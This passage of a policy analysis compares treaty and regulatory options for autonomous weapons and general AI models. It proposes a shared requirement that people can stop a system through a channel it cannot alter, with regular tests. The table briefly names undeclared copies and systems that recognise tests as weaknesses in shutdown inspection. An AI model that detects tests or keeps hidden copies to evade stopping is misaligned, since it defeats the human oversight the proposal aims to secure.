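| Likely members | Most major military powers, if none objects | Many states, probably without the United States, China and Russia | Unclear; companies and mid-sized powers have moved first |
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons, perhaps defined more broadly | General models, possibly excluding military use |
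| Likely stopping rule | Deactivation where appropriate | Timely deactivation as a duty | A working shutdown mechanism, with tests of compliance |
| What inspectors could check | Receivers and timers, if governments allow access | The same, with a better chance of agreed access | Shutdown drills, power use and simulated stop orders |
| Main weakness | The veto | Missing rivals | Undeclared copies and systems that recognise tests |

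Governments can pursue a weapons treaty and a rule for general AI models at the same time. Many of the states that want a weapons treaty have also signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, and they could put the same requirement into each text: an authorised person must be able to stop the system through a channel the system cannot alter, and its owner must test that channel regularly and report failures. The treaty would add limits on how long a machine may operate out of contact, and the rule for general models would add tests of how they respond to orders to stop. Neither negotiation would have to wait for the other, so a veto in Geneva would not block progress on civilian AI.
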